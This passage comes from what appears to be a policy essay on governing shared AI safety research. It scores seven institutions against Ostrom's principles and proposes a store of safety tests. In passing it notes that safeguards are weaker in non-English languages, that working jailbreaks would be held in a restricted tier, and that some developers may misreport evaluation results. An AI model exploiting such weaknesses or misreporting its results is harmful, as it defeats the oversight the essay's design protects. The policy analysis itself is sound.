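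Its joint tests are mainly meant to improve testing methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Anyone can download that model, so the institutes did not have to exchange a company's secrets. Another test covered ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Members contributed speakers of languages that a single institute might have struggled to cover.

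In 2025 the network also tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. An agent can reach the same result in many ways, so the institutes had to examine its actions as well as its final answer. Working on the same tests helped them find differences in their methods that would otherwise have looked like differences between models.

### What rival states can share

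Cooperation between rival states carries additional risks. Bucknall and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies four: joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues then consider four areas of research:

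- Verification covers ways to check claims about AI, such as whether a country is keeping an agreement on how it trains models.
- Protocols are agreed procedures for developing, testing or managing AI safely.
- Infrastructure includes the shared computing systems and tools that researchers use.
- Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves.

They conclude that verification and protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation. Two countries can agree on how to handle an emergency, for instance, without revealing how their best models work. Evaluations are riskier when they concern weapons, because a good test of whether a model can help build one may contain sensitive knowledge about how to do it. Shared infrastructure could give a rival a way into other systems.

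These are judgments about broad areas, so governments would still have to assess each project separately. A test for whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice is an evaluation, but sharing it reveals little of military value. A verification system could expose secrets if inspectors had to see a model's code or training data.

Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on many research priorities. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. The planning committee, which included American and Chinese researchers, had prepared a draft of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which it revised in response to participants' comments. The document divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

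The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", such as some risk thresholds, evaluations and verification methods, where developers would benefit from sharing their work widely, even with competitors. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison is limited because regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, and AI developers have not faced equally strong controls.

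A second meeting, in May 2026, produced a revised list of priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The revised list added a fourth area, preparing society for accidents and misuse that developers fail to prevent. New priorities included safer open models and better oversight of AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

The Chinese participants in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes. The 2026 contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The revised document came with a report on managing AI agents, which drew on leading developers' accounts of their own practices. The report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records of its actions and making sure people can interrupt it.

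The broad participation suggests that rivalry does not prevent scientists from agreeing on what to study. But agreeing on a list is much easier than sharing results, and neither document obliges anyone to fund research or publish it. Even where a developer would lose nothing by sharing a result, producing it takes money and skilled people. In the earlier example, that expense was enough to stop all five laboratories from contributing.

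## What the cases have in common, and a design for AI safety research

The table compares the seven cases using Ostrom's eight principles. It scores one institution from each case, because a field such as open-source software varies too much for a single score. "Apache" stands for the Apache Software Foundation's projects, "NASA" for its aviation reporting system and "Forum" for the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The scores are judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could change several of them.

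| Principle | Met | Partly met or unclear, and why | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Genome project, GISAID, Apache, CVE, AILuminate, Forum | NASA: the rules limit which events qualify, but anyone may report | – |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | GISAID, NASA | Genome project: daily release threatened European patents more than American ones. Apache: most users give nothing back. CVE: one government pays for a catalogue the whole world uses. AILuminate: a worldwide test follows American norms. Forum: outsiders cannot see who contributes | – |
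| 3. A say in the rules | Apache, AILuminate, Forum | Genome project: laboratories agreed on rules at meetings, but two funders held most of the money. GISAID: scientists advise, but GISAID alone decides who gets a data feed. CVE: vendors have more say than the people who use the records | NASA |
| 4. Accountable monitoring | Genome project, Apache | GISAID: it detects leaks well, but its monitors do not answer to users. CVE: late records are easy to spot, poor ones are not. NASA: nobody verifies the reports. AILuminate: outsiders cannot check the grades. Forum: it has published no checks | – |
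| 5. Graduated sanctions | Genome project, NASA | GISAID: penalties vary, but not with the seriousness of the breach. Apache: struggling projects report more often and may then retire, but for weakness rather than misconduct. CVE: the Board has asked for a ladder of penalties but does not have one yet. AILuminate: an accident can lead to a permanent ban. Forum: it has published no penalties | – |
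| 6. Cheap, quick conflict resolution | CVE | Genome project: the dispute with Germany lasted about a year. Apache: votes settle proposals, but the losers' main remedy is to leave. NASA: it punishes nobody, so it has few disputes to settle. AILuminate: MLCommons investigates complaints about its own grades. Forum: no public information | GISAID |
| 7. Freedom to organise | GISAID, Apache, AILuminate | Genome project: government agencies set the terms of many grants. CVE: the Board has not seen the contract that keeps the programme running. NASA: the FAA may not ask for reports, but it funds the system. Forum: competition law leaves some agreements in doubt | – |
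| 8. Nested organisation | Genome project, Apache, CVE, NASA | – | GISAID, AILuminate, Forum |

Apache's projects fully meet five principles and the Forum meets two, although four of the Forum's doubtful scores are due to secrecy. The totals do not predict how long an institution lasts. NASA's system fully meets only three principles but has run for fifty years, longer than any of the others. Pilots have no vote on its rules, but those who file reports get protection from penalties, which may matter more to them than a vote.

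### Patterns and exceptions

In five of the seven cases, the scarce resource was the time of reviewers or maintainers. Apache needs senior developers to accept changes, the CVE Program needs people to check flaws, and NASA needs analysts. AILuminate needs people to write and label prompts, and the Forum needs experts who can judge what is safe to share. The genome project and GISAID had a different problem: persuading laboratories to hand over data before publishing papers on it. Safety research has both problems, since companies hesitate to share bad results and someone has to check whatever they do share.

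Penalties without an independent judge can drive users away. Nextstrain lost its GISAID feed, had no outside body to appeal to, and now works with data from the open archives. This is only one dispute, and the genome project went differently. Its laboratories had no independent judge either, but they stayed because they would have lost their grants by leaving. Penalties without an independent judge probably do the most damage when users have an alternative.

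Relying on a single funder is risky, as the CVE Program found in April 2025. But a dominant funder can also enforce good rules, and the genome laboratories might not have released data early if two funders had not insisted on it. The risk of relying on one funder is greatest once the rules work and everyone depends on the money.

Closed membership makes companies more willing to share, but it also hides failure because outsiders cannot judge what the Forum's members exchange. NASA keeps its sources secret but publishes many reports without names, so outsiders can still see its work.

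### arXiv's cap on submissions

Review can quickly become a bottleneck, as it has at arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check the submissions, and they used to restrain the few people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has put that limit in doubt.

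| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, because they also take up moderators' time, and that a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by having different co-authors submit papers.

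The October total, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was about 4 per cent higher than September's, but one month is too short to judge the cap, because submissions might have risen faster without it. The cap limits each person's papers but not the number of people who submit. It is also the same for all subjects, although The Insider reports that AI submissions had grown more than sixfold in two years while those in other subjects had doubled. Ostrom's second principle would suggest different limits for different fields.

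In May arXiv had already introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. The evidence might be an invented reference or a chatbot's comment left in the paper. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the author's papers before arXiv will. Unlike GISAID's procedure, this one has a separate judge, but it has no milder first step, so an author could be banned for a year over a single careless submission.

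### Commons or public good?

Some scholars want communities to govern the resources behind AI as commons. Garrido-Merchán makes the most systematic proposal. His 2026 taxonomy pairs each of five kinds of resource (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with each of Ostrom's eight principles. For each of the 40 combinations, he grades how developed existing institutions are on a four-point scale from nascent to mature.

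Among the resources, data scores best, because trusts and cooperatives have established legal forms, and energy scores worst. Among the governance principles, graduated sanctions scores worst. If several hospitals train a model together, for example, their only remedy against a member that contributes corrupted results is to expel it. The grades are Garrido-Merchán's own reading of the literature, and he says the grid is not a measurement.

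His main claim is that a commons lasts only if it pools several kinds of resource, because otherwise a company can control whatever remains outside the pool. An openly released model, for instance, gives people little independence if only its developer has the data and computing power to make the next one. That is a real weakness, but he doesn't compare how long different arrangements have survived. Open-source software is one of the oldest of the ten types he lists, and he classes it as pooling only knowledge.

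His account of benchmarks is more directly useful. A benchmark is a commons if it has clear rules for contributors, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated items. A benchmark that is published and then abandoned is merely open access.

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the eight principles into questions for people who want to set up a commons. The framework, which came out of the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, covers money, labour and behaviour as well as data. Its questions include how to value contributors' time and how people should behave in the community's forum.

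Some of Ostrom's principles change when they are applied to data. Her boundary around a pasture becomes a shared purpose that determines who may contribute and use data. Ruhaak and colleagues also use her seventh principle, the right to organise, to ask whether the community's decisions comply with laws such as data protection law. Nesting can mean splitting up a large commons or ensuring that separate ones can exchange data. The questions can help founders notice what they have forgotten, but they are not evidence about which answers work.

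Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, start from economics instead. Much of the benefit of safer models goes to people who do not pay for them. Companies and states therefore tend to free-ride and the market supplies too little safety, which is an argument for public funding.

The exception is when one party gains enough from the good to pay for it whatever the others do. In the earlier example of five laboratories, a laboratory that gained 1.2 from each unit it paid, instead of 0.4, would have contributed without any agreement.

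How best to spend public money depends on the problem. If one discovery could help everyone, such as a better way to prove that a system is safe, it makes sense to concentrate funds on the most promising teams. If one careless developer could endanger everyone, it is better to spread basic testing to every country where people develop AI. Blomquist and colleagues also see risks in treating safety as a global public good. Doing so could weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger, and companies may invest less in safety research if they have to give away the results.

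The two approaches are compatible. The public-good argument explains why governments should help pay, and Ostrom's principles deal with decisions that a grant does not settle, such as who checks a test and when to retire it.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, combines public money with shared control. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative Advantage*, its 23 member states contribute based on the size of their economies. Germany provides about 21 per cent of the budget and Serbia less than a quarter of 1 per cent, yet each has one vote. CERN does no military work and must make its results generally available. CERN is an encouraging model but an easier case than AI safety, because its members share machines that few of them could afford alone, and its discoveries rarely give one company an advantage over another.

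### A design for a shared store of safety tests

The cases suggest how researchers could run a shared store of safety tests and results. Every Eval Ever already pools public results. Batzner and colleagues say that everyone needs this kind of infrastructure but no single organisation has enough incentive to build it. The design below adds hidden tests, restricted access, penalties and appeals. Its numbers are illustrative.

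| Principle | Rule | Who applies it | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Three tiers of access, with a public list of what each contains and who may use it | An access committee | The NIH's controlled database of genetic and health data |
| 2. Fit and proportion | Members submit no more tests than they have reviewed for others | Staff | Törbel's limit on cows; the genome project's limit on how much a centre could claim |
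| 3. A say in the rules | Developers, independent researchers, public institutes and buyers of AI each elect a quarter of the board | The board | Apache's votes; AILuminate's open working group |
| 4. Monitoring | Staff rerun a random tenth of reported results | Staff who answer to the board | Genome laboratories' checks on each other's raw data |
| 5. Sanctions | A private notice, then a public correction, suspension and finally expulsion | Staff for the first two steps, the board for the others | Castellón's small fines |
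| 6. Disputes | A decision on every appeal within 30 days | A panel that took no part in the original decision | Valencia's water court; the CVE Program's deadlines |
| 7. Freedom to organise | Shared warnings are lawful under competition law, and plaintiffs cannot use them as evidence | Legislators and competition agencies | The FAA's promise not to use reports to NASA |
| 8. Nesting | Specialist groups run the tests in their own fields, while the centre sets formats and identifiers | The groups and the centre | The CVE Program's Roots |

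**Access.** Anyone could use the open tier, which would contain test descriptions, scores, the settings used to produce those scores, and most retired tests. Registered researchers who promise not to train models on the material could also see practice prompts and individual responses.

The restricted tier would hold the current hidden prompts, working jailbreaks and other hazardous material. Approved evaluators could run these tests on the store's computers but not take copies. Tests that might help someone build a weapon would stay with government institutes, and the store would receive only the scores. Blomquist and colleagues similarly suggest that trusted intermediaries handle sensitive findings. To avoid the delays genome researchers face, the committee would have ten working days to decide, and one approval would cover everything in a tier except material with special risks.

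A company that insists on running its own model would still receive the hidden prompts. The store could reduce this problem by testing a copy of the model on computers run by a neutral party if the developer agrees, and by replacing prompts more often if it does not.

**Credit.** Each record would name the people who built, ran and reviewed the test. Every Eval Ever offers co-authorship for significant contributions, and the store could extend this to reviewers, whose work otherwise does little for their careers. Contributors would also have six months to publish the first full analysis of their data. Everyone else could use the data immediately and publish urgent safety warnings. A fixed date would avoid the disputes GISAID's users had over whether someone had made "best efforts" to collaborate.

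**Retirement.** Every test would have a retirement date from the start, which the review board could bring forward or postpone. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a plan and lists seven reasons to retire a test, including saturation, contamination and mistakes in the answers. One study it cites found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined in a widely used test of general knowledge. The board can replace bad questions and issue a new version if only some are bad, but it should retire a test that measures something that no longer matters.

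Retiring tests also saves reviewers time. Suppose the store accepts 60 tests a year, and each takes 60 hours to check in its first year and 30 hours to maintain each year after that. If the store retires tests after three years, the work levels off at 7,200 hours a year, about enough for five full-time reviewers. If it never retires any, the work reaches 10,800 hours in the fifth year and grows by 1,800 hours every year after that.

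**Checks and appeals.** Rerunning a tenth of the results would catch most persistent cheating. A company that misreported ten results would have a 65 per cent chance of having at least one rerun. With thirty false results, the chance would be 96 per cent. Because scores vary randomly, staff would ask for an explanation before treating a difference between the reported and rerun scores as a breach.

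A member who appealed would keep its access until the panel ruled, unless it had leaked hazardous material. In that case the store would suspend access at once and the panel would rule within a week. The member and the board would each choose one panellist, and those two would choose a third. The same panel could hear appeals from a developer whose test the board had retired.

**Money.** Governments, AI companies and foundations would share the costs, and none would provide more than a quarter of the budget. The store would also keep a year's costs in reserve, enough to replace its largest funder's contribution for four years. Governments could pay in proportion to the size of their economies, as CERN's members do, and companies in proportion to their revenue. As at CERN, paying more would not buy extra votes.

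### Objections to the design

Leading companies could use everything in the open tier and contribute nothing. Garrido-Merchán observes that the richest users of a benchmark tend to gain the most from it and do the least to maintain it. The store could refuse to test such a company's models on its hidden prompts, but the company could rely on its internal tests unless customers or regulators wanted the store's scores. Public money would keep the store running despite free riders, but they could still withhold bad results. For the most serious dangers, a legal duty to report is a better remedy than any membership rule.

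The companies that did join might take control. They have the most money and many of the experts. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI laboratories also have little incentive to retire benchmarks that make their models look good. The limits on funding and board seats would help, as would a rule that nobody votes on a test of their own company's product. *Collaborative Advantage* credits CERN's respected scientists with protecting it from capture by industry and the military. That protection would be weaker here, because many respected AI researchers work for the companies whose models the store would test. The store would also need those companies' permission to test unreleased models, which no voting rule can change.

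Criminals or hostile governments might steal the jailbreaks and other hazardous material. Keeping the material on the store's own computers would leave fewer copies to protect, but would make the collection a more valuable target. Restricting access also hurts defenders, because a small developer cannot fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The store should therefore privately warn every developer a jailbreak affects, much as NASA alerts the organisation that can fix a hazard. Some findings will still be too dangerous to collect in one place.

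Sharing safety research could also speed up the development of more capable models. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Research that makes a model more reliable, for example, also makes it a better product. They consider monitoring tools, testing procedures and incident response plans easier to separate from capabilities. Most of the store's contents would belong to that safer group, but a good test of whether an agent can carry out a long cyberattack also gives developers a target to train towards. The committee could publish the scores on such a test and withhold the tasks and solutions. Doubtful material should start in the restricted tier and move to a more open one only after review, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

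The hardest objection to answer is that AI changes faster than communities make rules. The CVE Program spent almost two years on one revision of its rules, about the time it took for arXiv's submissions to double. If submissions to the store doubled too, the reviewers' workload would eventually rise from 7,200 hours to 14,400. The rule that members must review as many tests as they submit would help, because more tests would bring more reviewers. It would not guarantee careful reviews, so staff would have to check a sample of those as well.

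The store's director could act quickly against sudden problems, such as a flood of machine-written tests, by issuing a temporary rule that lapses after 90 days unless the board confirms it. Because the store's results would still lag behind the newest models, every score should show the date of the test and the exact version of the model, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence about the model's successor.
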